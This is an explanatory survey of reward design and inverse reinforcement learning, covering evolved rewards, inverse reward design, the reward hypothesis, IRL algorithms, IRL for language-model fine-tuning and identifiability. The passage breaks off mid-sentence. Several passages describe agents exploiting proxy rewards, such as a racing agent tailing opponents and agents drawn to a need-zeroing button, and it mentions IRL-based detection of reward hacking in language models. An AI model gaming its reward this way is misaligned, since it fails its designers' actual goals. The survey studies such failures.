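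Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated animals without using a central fitness score. Each animal inherited a parent's reward function, with mutations, and learned from it throughout its life. Well-fed animals were more likely to have offspring and less likely to die. Positive rewards for food evolved from random starting values, as expected. Rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. The strongly positive rewards are surprising because movement uses energy, and rewarding it can make an animal waste energy. Evolution by this route produces rewards that are good enough for survival, a weaker standard than the optimum in the definition.

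Metoyer tested whether a reward found by search carries over to new situations. The search covered rewards for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each event relieved a simulated need, much as food relieves hunger. On a puzzle not used in the search, the selected reward beat both the task reward alone and a novelty bonus, but the agent solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. With a hand-designed reward that counted the puzzle's own key and locked door, the agent solved it in all 20.

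Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original puzzles with a new button that set every need to zero, which the reward function counted as relief. The average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. No such button existed during the search, so the search could not select against rewards that made it attractive.

### Rewards that people write

The search for a reward still needs a fitness function. A researcher chose it in most of these experiments, and Kanagawa and Doya wrote the formulas for birth and death in theirs. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) argues that the rewards of artificial agents in general come from people. Three well-known systems illustrate this.

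AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had a reward about as simple as possible: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. Even so, its designers had to choose a rule set that a computer could score, because human players agree between themselves when a game is over and who has won, and rule sets differ in rare cases.

OpenAI's system for the team video game Dota 2 used a weighted sum of many signals from the game as its reward. People who knew the game well chose the signals and weights at the start of the project and later adjusted them a handful of times. A version trained with rewards only for winning and losing learned about ten times more slowly.

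Sony's racing agent for Gran Turismo got rewards for progress around the track and penalties for hitting walls or leaving the course. Against a fast opponent, it learned to follow closely behind, where it made plenty of progress without risking a crash. The designers then added a reward for passing.

The Dota result resembles the hungry-thirsty one. Winning corresponds to fitness, and the extra signals, like the thirst penalty, help a limited learner find out sooner what leads to success. The Gran Turismo designers also carried out a search, using their own judgment of the driving as the fitness function.

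Mathewson distinguishes the "RL Problem" of maximizing a given reward from the "Reward Problem" of turning a vague idea of good behavior into a reward, and thinks researchers have neglected the second. Some colleagues reply that a good algorithm should work with any reward, so the reward's source doesn't matter. Mathewson answers that nobody can know this if researchers test algorithms only on rewards they designed themselves. Mathewson accepts that evolution might slowly discover useful rewards, but expects people to continue to judge whether the resulting behavior is intelligent.

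A system from late 2026 tests this claim. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) used language models to write a population of reward functions as short programs, without targeting any particular task. One model chose which functions to modify and how, another wrote the code, and a new agent trained on each result. A reward function stayed in the population if the agent trained on it scored higher on it than random behavior and every other agent in the population.

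On ten card-handling tasks that the researchers had fixed beforehand, a controller that learned to switch between the evolved agents did better after 10,000 episodes than agents trained from scratch on each task did after 20,000. People didn't write most of these rewards, but they did write the survival rule, which favors rewards that an agent can learn and that call for distinctive behavior, whether or not anybody wants that behavior.

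### Rewards from an agent's own goals

Mathewson's claim concerns machines. For people, some researchers think reward comes from the person's own goals. On this view, proving a theorem is rewarding to a mathematician because the mathematician wants to prove it, and raising happy children or doing the right thing is rewarding for the same reason. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) objects that this leads to a regress. People aren't born wanting to prove theorems, so they must have acquired the goal, presumably by learning. But learning needs something to aim at, which the goal was supposed to provide. If an earlier goal provided it, we then have to explain how people acquired that earlier goal.

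De Font-Reaulx is also unconvinced by the obvious way to stop the regress, which is to say that reward consists of innate signals, such as those from food, sex and pain. Love and science would then be mere means to such signals, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces them, which people tend to regard as a malfunction.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about value, just as retinal signals are evidence about distance. A person who learns that a doughnut has 600 calories may want it less without tasting it, and one who knows that a pleasant signal is artificial can discount it, as they would an optical illusion. On this view, ordinary temporal-difference learning still converges to the right values if the signals are correct on average, but not if they are biased, for instance because sweetness stands in for healthy food.

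De Font-Reaulx's proposal stops the regress by assuming that the mind is trying to estimate a fixed quantity. It defines this quantity by its role in motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. In standard reinforcement learning, a reward both teaches the agent and defines what it should aim for, and the proposal separates these two roles.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

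*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the reward function a designer writes for a robot from what the designer wants, and treats the first as evidence about the second. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function has no sensible penalty for it, and a robot that follows that function literally will drive straight through lava.

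The remedy is to interpret the reward in light of the environments Alice had in mind. The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward function to the extent that it produces good behavior *there*:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return)

The designer writes the reward with a training environment in mind. The true return is the value to the designer of the behavior that this reward produces in that environment. The parameter β represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards.

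In the warehouse example, suppose the designer was choosing between a penalty of 4 for the wet floor and no penalty, and β is 1. If −4 matches how much the designer wants to avoid the puddle, writing −4 sends the robot down the hall for a true return of 8.1, while writing 0 sends it through the puddle for a return of 5. The formula then gives a 96 percent chance that the designer writes −4. If the designer doesn't mind puddles, writing −4 still yields 8.1, but writing 0 yields 9, and the chance of writing −4 drops to 29 percent. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely and then finds −4 in its code should be about 77 percent sure that puddles matter to the designer.

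Now the robot moves to a building with a forklift lane, which its code gives a reward of 0. The original warehouse had no such lane, so a designer who wanted the robot to avoid forklift lanes would have written the same code as one who didn't care about them. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about forklift lanes as it was at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with cautious planning, which gives extra weight to the bad possibilities. In their simulated "Lavaland", the robot went around the lava even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had to work from raw sensor features. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched gave conflicting readings on some squares, with one indicating the target and the other grass. A robot that took its reward literally went to those squares, because the reward relied on only one of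 the sensors. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors indicated.

The method requires knowing which environments the designer considered, and real designers may not have kept a list. The caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids whatever its designer never tested will avoid new corridors that are safe to use.

Singh and colleagues separated the reward from what the designer really wants for a different reason. In their framework, an agent can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's goal, because the agent is limited. Inverse reward design instead treats the difference as a mistake that comes from the designer's limits and should be corrected.

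### Can one number express any goal?

Finding the right reward is difficult, and for some goals none may exist. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals this is true of.

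They describe a goal as a set of preferences among histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles on histories. Their Markov Reward Theorem states that a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- *Completeness.* For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
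- *Independence.* If A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Adding the same first step before A and B can weaken the preference between them but can't reverse it. The step alone determines how much it weakens.

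The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that each complete history has a utility, u. A designer could then define the reward for a step as the increase in utility it brings, but that reward might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom rules this out. It makes utility take the form

u(step, then h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

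which is the familiar rule for returns, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a similar axiom, memorylessness, under which an agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures.

Here is a goal that fails the fifth axiom. A security robot makes two rounds a night and checks one aisle on each. Its owner wants it to cover both the east and west aisles, in either order. On the second round, the reward must be higher for whichever aisle the robot hasn't checked yet, so no fixed pair of rewards for east and west works in both cases. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a 2021 proof that there are always sets of acceptable policies that no reward of this kind can pick out.

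The owner can easily solve the problem by including the first aisle in the robot's description of its state. Whose goal it is also matters. Bowling and colleagues first consider an agent's own goals, which concern only what the agent observes. They then extend the theorem to a designer's goals, which concern what the designer observes, and the designer may observe more than the agent. An owner whose screen shows which aisles are done can send the right reward for the second round, but the robot will still need a memory to act on it.

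Other objections are harder to solve with engineering. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked or judged equally good. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared. A person who is indifferent between an apple and a banana judges them equally good, but may have no ranking of justice against mercy. Anyone who writes a reward function has to rank such values anyway, because the function gives every outcome a number.

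*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that agents need several rewards at once. It responds to a hypothesis by David Silver and others that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence. One of its arguments is that weighted sums miss some sensible compromises. Suppose one delivery plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme plans always gets at least 5 and the balanced plan gets 4, so no weighted sum selects the balanced plan. This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against single numbers, because scoring each plan by the lower of its two marks gives 0, 0 and 4, which selects the balanced plan.

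Limits and strict priorities are a more serious challenge. Suppose a manager wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the chance of an accident is at most 10 percent. A slow plan makes 5 deliveries with no risk, and a fast plan makes 10 with a 20 percent risk, so the manager prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot works or stays parked. The fast plan's overall risk falls to 10 percent, which is allowed, and its expected number of deliveries is 5, compared with 2.5 for the slow plan. The manager therefore switches to the fast plan, which violates independence.

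A rule that safety always comes first violates continuity. No extra speed could make up for even a one-in-a-trillion increase in risk, so there is no break-even gamble.

Bowling and colleagues accept that such goals fall outside the theorem. The disagreement is over whether this counts against the goals or against the axioms. The manager's preference does look strange after the coin has landed, because if the robot has to work, it will carry out a plan with a 20 percent risk, which the manager had ruled out. But regulators often set limits on average risk, and it is hard to call them all irrational.

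Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution has one objective, but animals have many, such as relieving pain at once and hunger within hours or days, which the paper claims a single signal couldn't combine. The hungry-thirsty agent is a small counterexample, since its best reward put food and water on one scale. The paper's practical argument seems stronger. An agent that learns about speed and safety separately can adjust quickly when its owner's priorities change, while one that has only received the total reward has to learn again.

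Even when all five axioms hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing it, but the procedure needs the preferences as input, including those about gambles. Few people could state these for a warehouse, let alone for a conversation. Mathewson points out that a correct reward may also be useless for learning if it arrives so rarely that the agent never encounters it.

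## How can a reward be inferred from behavior?

People who couldn't state their preferences about gambles still act on preferences. A worker who has never quantified how much they want to avoid a wet floor still walks around it, and the length of the detour is evidence of how much avoiding it matters to them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses this kind of evidence to infer a reward.

Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. Nobody can observe the reward functions of people and animals directly, so inferring them might help explain what they do. It might also help engineers, who often know which things matter in a task but not how to weigh them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car. Its designer would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians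 matter than stop signs, but records of human driving already reflect some weighting of the two.

A car could also copy the driver instead of inferring a reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, preferred to infer the reward because they considered it, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the warehouse robot watches a worker who always takes the hall and whose reward for stepping in the puddle is −4. Builders then divert the hall, so this route takes eight moves and returns only 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78. A robot that copied the worker's policy would still take the hall, but one that learned the worker's reward would recalculate and go through the yard, as the worker would, because the yard returns 7.29 and the wet floor only 5.

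### Rewards that make the behavior optimal

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case. They assumed that the demonstrator's policy is optimal, that the learner knows this policy in full, and that it also knows where every action leads. Each state has its own reward, and R is the list of these rewards. If we call the demonstrator's action in every state a₁, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

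(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P₁ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's action, Pₐ is the same table for the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The Bellman equation for the demonstrator is V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The inequality therefore requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The immediate reward drops out because it depends only on the state the agent is already in.

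In the warehouse, each route that the worker rejects at the dock gives one inequality. Let w be the unknown penalty for the wet patch, and keep the shelf at 10. The first location in the hall is then worth 8.1, the wet patch 9 − w, and the first location in the yard 7.29. The wet patch's value now includes its own penalty because rewards belong to locations. The hall is optimal if 8.1 ≥ 9 − w, which means w ≥ 0.9. The inequality for the yard, 8.1 ≥ 7.29, holds for any w. So if the worker always takes the hall, we can infer only that the penalty is at least 0.9.

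If the shelf's reward is unknown too, a reward of zero everywhere also fits the behavior, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for rewards that, within a size limit, maximize the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best action. They also preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can find such rewards efficiently.

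With the shelf fixed at 10, raising the penalty w widens the hall's lead over the second-best route, the wet floor, until w = 1.71, where the wet floor and the yard tie at 7.29. Raising w further doesn't widen the hall's lead over the second-best route, so a mild preference for small rewards selects 1.71. The worker's behavior fits 1.71, 4 and 40 equally well, so the choice of 1.71 comes from the preferences for a wide lead and small rewards.

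Ng and Russell also handled the more realistic case where the learner has only some recorded trips. But they treated the behavior as optimal in all their algorithms, and named imperfect demonstrators as an important problem for later work.

### Matching feature counts

Suppose a new worker makes ten trips, nine down the hall and one across the wet floor. If the penalty for the wet floor is above 0.9, the one crossing was a mistake, and if it is below 0.9, the nine trips down the hall were mistakes. All ten trips are optimal only if the penalty is exactly 0.9, which is unlikely.

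Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the question by setting a less demanding goal. Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trips, their method represents the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, measurable facts about a situation such as a car's speed. The learner knows the features but not the weights. In the warehouse, the features could be entering the puddle and reaching the shelf. The worker's average discounted counts are 0.1 for the puddle and 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.819 for the shelf.

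A robot with the same two counts must earn the same average return as the worker, whatever the weights are, because the return is just the weights times the counts. Finding such a robot takes a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the worker beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
3. Find the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
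4. Repeat until no weights give the worker a noticeable lead over all of them.

Here is the whole run for a robot that starts by crossing the wet floor. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so the last row scales them to make the shelf worth 10.

| Round | Weight on puddle | Weight on shelf | Best route | Puddle count | Shelf count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | – | Wet floor | 1 | 0.90 |
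| 1 | −0.90 | −0.08 | Yard | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −1.71 | 10 | Hall | 0 | 0.81 |

The first weights wrongly treat even reaching the shelf as slightly bad. They are chosen to favor the worker as much as possible, and the robot that crosses the wet floor arrives sooner than the worker does on average. The second round corrects this by including the yard robot, which arrives late. After that, a robot that takes the hall nine times in ten and the wet floor once in ten matches both of the worker's counts exactly, and the loop ends.

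If the true penalty for the puddle is 4, this robot earns an average of 7.79, the same as the worker, although no round produced a penalty of 4. Abbeel and Ng proved more generally that their algorithm ends after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The weights are mostly a means of finding that policy. The policy also reproduces the worker's mistakes, so the robot earns less than the 8.1 it would earn by always taking the hall.

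### The most random explanation

Inferring a reward from imperfect behavior requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. *Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, bases its assumption on a general statistical rule. When several probability distributions fit the data, the rule is to choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, because it adds the least information beyond the data.

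Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the result step by step. Of all the policies that match the demonstrator's feature counts, take the one whose actions are most random. It has the form

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

V is a "soft" maximum, a little higher than the best action value, and Q is the reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. In the derivation, the feature weights are Lagrange multipliers, one for each count the policy has to match, and they serve as rewards.

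As a model of people, the formula describes someone who usually picks the better action and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Every action has a nonzero probability, so a single walk through the puddle doesn't rule out any reward function.

The ten trips now give a number. Leave out the yard for the moment. The hall returns 8.1 and the wet floor 9 − w, so the hall is better by w − 0.9. Let β measure how reliably the person picks the better route, with 0 meaning a coin flip and large values meaning almost no mistakes. The log-odds of choosing the hall are then

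log [P(hall) / P(wet floor)] = β(w − 0.9)

The worker chose the hall nine times to one, and log 9 is about 2.2. With β = 1, this gives w = 0.9 + 2.2, or about 3.1.

In bigger problems nobody can solve for the weights directly, so the algorithm adjusts them a little at a time. It computes the policy for the current weights, compares the policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's, and changes the weights to reduce the difference. With w = 0, the model predicts that the worker will cross the puddle on 71 percent of trips. The worker actually crosses on 10 percent, so the algorithm raises the penalty. At w = 2 the prediction is still 25 percent, and at w = 3.1 it matches the observed 10 percent.

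The estimate depends heavily on β. With β = 2, the same ten trips imply a penalty of about 2.0, and with β = 0.5, about 5.3. The estimate is also based on very little data. Two crossings in ten trips would have given 2.3, and none would have pushed it toward infinity. If the true penalty is 4 and β is 1, a worker has about a 36 percent chance of crossing the puddle at least once in ten trips, so 3.1 is a reasonable estimate from so few trips.

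Including the yard again gives some information about β. At β = 1, the model predicts about four trips through the yard for every nine down the hall. A worker who never goes through the yard is probably more reliable than β = 1 implies, which lowers the estimated penalty.

Ziebart's group applied the method to GPS records from drivers on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. They used about 20 features to infer how drivers choose their routes, and could predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. *Bayesian IRL*, a related approach from 2007, makes a similar assumption about mistakes but produces a probability for every possible reward function instead of a single best one. Gleave and Toyer note that this is hard outside small environments.

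### When outcomes involve luck

When actions have certain outcomes, the 2008 model makes the probability of a whole trip proportional to exp(return). Gleave and Toyer show that extending this formula to random outcomes, by multiplying by the probability of each random event, can give wrong predictions. In their example, an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The formula treats the lucky version of the shortcut as a trip the agent can choose, and only subtracts log 2, or about 0.7, from its return. With enough discounting, it predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut, even though the safe path always has a higher expected return. An algorithm that uses this formula will therefore infer the wrong rewards from people who don't gamble this way.

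Ziebart's later version, *maximum causal entropy IRL*, removes the error. It counts the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when making each one, but not the randomness in the world. The formulas for π and V above come from this later version. The two versions agree when every action has only one possible outcome, as in the warehouse.

### Adversarial IRL

Maximum causal entropy IRL has to solve a complete planning problem every time it adjusts the reward, which requires a model of the world. A robot arm learning from camera images has no such model. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method, instead trained a policy alongside the reward and used the policy's attempts to estimate the behavior that the current reward would produce.

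Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a contest. One network, the *discriminator*, tries to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's, while the policy tries to pass for the demonstrator. The discriminator's estimate that an action came from the demonstrator must take the form

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)]

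where f is the function it learns. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. This is f plus a bonus for randomness, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

Training converges when the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator does no better than chance, with D = ½ everywhere. At that point f equals log π. In the warehouse without the yard, f is log 0.9 = −0.11 for the hall and log 0.1 = −2.30 for the wet floor. Fu and colleagues point out that these values are soft advantages. They reproduce the worker's behavior in the original building, but they score the first move at the dock rather than the puddle itself. When the builders divert the hall, a robot trained on these advantages still takes the hall, so learning this kind of reward is no better than copying the policy.

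Fu and colleagues therefore split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are a form of potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policies are optimal. They let the discriminator represent the long-run consequences of a move separately, so that g can represent only the reward. If each action has a deterministic outcome, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are connected in a suitable way, then g recovers the true reward plus a constant and h recovers the optimal value function plus a constant. The algorithm learns both functions from the same demonstrations, without ever observing a reward.

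To test this, they hid a known reward from the algorithm. In small random worlds with 16 states and a reward in only one of them, the method recovered the reward. In simulated robot tasks, it imitated the demonstrators about as well as GAIL, an adversarial method that learns a policy but no usable reward. When the robot's body or surroundings changed after the demonstrations, it did much better than GAIL. However, the demonstrators were agents that had learned from the hidden reward, so they behaved much as the method assumes, which people may not do.

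Good imitation scores can also mislead. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an episode ends when the robot falls. Gleave and Toyer report that an agent can seem competent there if it gets the same positive reward at every step. Some IRL programs use a network that can only produce positive rewards, so they can appear to solve Hopper without learning anything from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

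### Demonstrators who teach

All these methods assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) raises two problems with this approach. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the person's reward function will want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. This is easy to fix. The second is that efficient behavior is often a poor way to teach. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would point out where the spare supplies are, which they would have no reason to do when making a cup alone.

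"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models reward inference as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. Each sees what the other does. The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but both do so in the best solutions because it raises their shared reward.

In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Say θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will conclude that the person wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore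 does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 so that the robot makes the more valuable batch.

Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to 51 pairs, worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that expert behavior isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects expert behavior.

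They tested this with a simulated person steering a robot around a grid, using 500 random reward functions with 3 features and 500 with 10. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL and then acted alone. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstration might visit two good areas. The robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations and estimated the reward function more accurately.

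The size of the benefit depended on how reliable the robot expected the person to be, which β measures in the warehouse. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behavior, and it learns little if it expects perfection, because many reward functions share the same perfect path. The teacher did best when the robot expected reliability between these extremes.

The theory shows how to compute the best pair of strategies when someone can prescribe both the person's and the robot's. In practice, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can program the person, so a real teacher and robot each have to guess how the other will interpret their actions.

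### Demonstrations for language models

Text generation avoids some of the obstacles found in robotics. In their survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe it as a decision process with only the reward missing. The result of adding a token is certain and known, so the simple maximum-entropy formula, which fails when outcomes are random, is safe to use. The survey uses a broad definition of IRL that includes learning rewards from people's comparisons of answers as well as from demonstrations, such as answers written by experts.

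Developers usually train on such answers by *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it. This looks like pure imitation. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that it is also a form of IRL. Treat the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens as action values Q, with V as their soft maximum, so that log π = Q − V. An IRL method called IQ-Learn looks for the Q that maximizes, on average over the demonstrations,

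Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

With no discounting (γ = 1), each bracket is the reward that Q implies for that token. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) inside each bracket makes the V terms cancel across the answer, leaving Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ), the fine-tuning objective. The proof also assumes no extra penalty on the size of the reward.

Rearranging the same terms gives log π = r + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). A fine-tuned model's log-probability for a token is thus a reward for that token plus potential-based shaping, so developers can read a reward for every token from the model. But an agent that maximizes this reward plus the usual bonus for randomness will reproduce the fine-tuned model, so the proof alone gives no reason to expect further training to help.

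Log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them favors short answers. *Beyond Imitation* improves the reward by subtracting the log-probabilities of a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The new reward is high for tokens that the second half of training made more likely. In one example, a worked answer about overtime pay wrongly multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

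They fine-tuned four base models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 demonstrations and then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the new models' answers to the fine-tuned models' in 55 to 67 percent of comparisons across three benchmarks. Without the halfway copy, the figure fell to between 40 and 51 percent, so the gain depended on the subtraction. Rewarding each token mattered less consistently. When they gave the same total reward only at the end of the answer, three of the models lost between 1 and 6 points, while the fourth, Mistral, lost 11 to 14 and did slightly worse than its fine-tuned version.

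*rePIRL* (2026) uses expert solutions to learn a reward for each step of a reasoning problem. The exact maximum-entropy calculation would have to cover every possible solution, so the method trains a policy together with the reward and approximates the calculation using samples from that policy. Guided cost learning does much the same for robots.

Most of these rewards are neural networks that people can't read. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the reward as a computer program, and improved it by evolutionary search until it explained the expert's behavior. They tested the method on simulated robots, grid puzzles and Android phone tasks, and agents trained on the resulting programs performed well. An engineer can read such a program to check whether it rewards finishing the task or something that merely happened in every demonstration.

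IRL can also use a trained model's answers as demonstrations. A developer may not know what a model learned to pursue during training, but can collect as many of its answers as needed. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied IRL to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to be less toxic. The inferred rewards approximated the original training objective, and models trained on them often avoided toxic text as well as the originals or better. *IR³* (2026) uses a contrastive form of IRL to look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Both uses depend on how closely the inferred reward resembles the one that produced the behavior. *Insights from the Inverse* found that its results varied with model size and that different reward functions could explain the same answers.

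## How much does behavior reveal about the reward behind it?

Two things limit what we can learn about a reward from behavior. First, many rewards lead to the same behavior, so even a perfect record of behavior leaves several candidates. Second, every method in the previous section relies on a *behavioral model*, an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they value, and that assumption may be wrong.

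In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how serious each problem is for the three models of the demonstrator that most IRL methods use. An *optimal* demonstrator always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return if every later choice is optimal. A *maximum causal entropy* demonstrator uses a similar formula, but its Q also accounts for the randomness of the demonstrator's own later choices. The two noisy models agree in the warehouse dock example because the worker makes no more choices after picking a route.

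### Rewards that fit the same behavior

A worker who always takes the hall reveals only that the penalty for the puddle is above 0.9. One who makes occasional mistakes reveals more, but even an unlimited record of that worker's trips can't fully determine the reward.

Behavior can't show when a reward arrives. Suppose one worker loses 4 on stepping in the puddle and gets 10 at the shelf. Another doesn't mind the puddle but dislikes arriving with wet shoes, so gets only 5.56 at the shelf after crossing it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the wet route returns −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 for the first worker and 0 + 0.9 × 5.56 ≈ 5 for the second, so the two behave identically. Their rewards differ by potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential here is 4.44 for the puddle and zero everywhere else.

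Behavior also can't show which outcome of a risky action matters. Suppose people slip on one crossing in ten. A worker who loses 4 units of reward on every crossing behaves just like one who loses 40 only when they slip, because both lose an average of 4 per crossing.

Skalse and Abate proved that, for both kinds of noisy demonstrator, two rewards produce the same behavior only if they differ by potential-based shaping, by moving reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward, or by both. An optimal demonstrator's behavior reveals much less about the reward. Whatever value we assign to each state, we can find rewards under which the demonstrator's actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions achieve less.

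None of this has to cause trouble in the building where the learner watched the worker. In that building, any reward that fits a noisy demonstrator ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. A reward that fits an optimal demonstrator gets the best policies right but may misrank the others. For example, the second-best route is the wet floor if the puddle's penalty is 1 and the yard if it is 4, but an optimal worker takes the hall either way. The reward is guaranteed to get even the best policies right only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best.

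### Using the reward somewhere new

Suppose the robot moves to a building with a less slippery floor, where people slip on one crossing in a hundred. For a worker who minds the puddle itself, the penalty for crossing is still 4 and the hall is still best. For a worker who minds slipping, the penalty falls to 0.4, so the wet floor returns 8.6, more than the hall's 8.1. The robot could not have learned which worker it was watching from anything it saw in the old building.

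Changing the discount factor has a similar effect when rewards differ in timing. With γ = 0.5, the hall returns 2.5. The wet floor returns 1 if the worker minds the puddle and 2.78 if the worker minds wet shoes.

One might expect a tiny change to do little harm, but Skalse and Abate proved that it can do a great deal. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. However small the change in the discount factor or in the odds of each outcome, the rewards that fit the observed behavior include pairs about as far apart as the scale allows. (For the discount factor, the only exception is a world where actions make no difference.)

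This is because the hidden amounts can be any size. For example, the reward could be 896 for entering the puddle and −990 for going on to the shelf. When γ is 0.9, the wet floor returns 896 − 891 = 5, as before. When γ is 0.89, it returns 14.9, nearly twice the hall's 7.9.

Probably nobody has such a reward, and the theorem matters less if we can rule it out. To do that, the learner needs to know that the true reward belongs to a narrower class. For example, if rewards depend only on the state and the action, slipping can't have its own reward, so that ambiguity disappears. If all the reward comes from a single transition, the ambiguity about timing disappears too. A general preference for small or simple rewards isn't enough, because it only selects one candidate for each behavior, and the person's actual reward may be another.

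### Watching people in several environments

Two rewards that predict the same behavior may predict different behavior when conditions change, so seeing how people behave under both conditions can help a learner tell the rewards apart. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed how much this helps when rewards depend only on states and actions and demonstrators follow the maximum causal entropy model.

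With one demonstrator and one environment, the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

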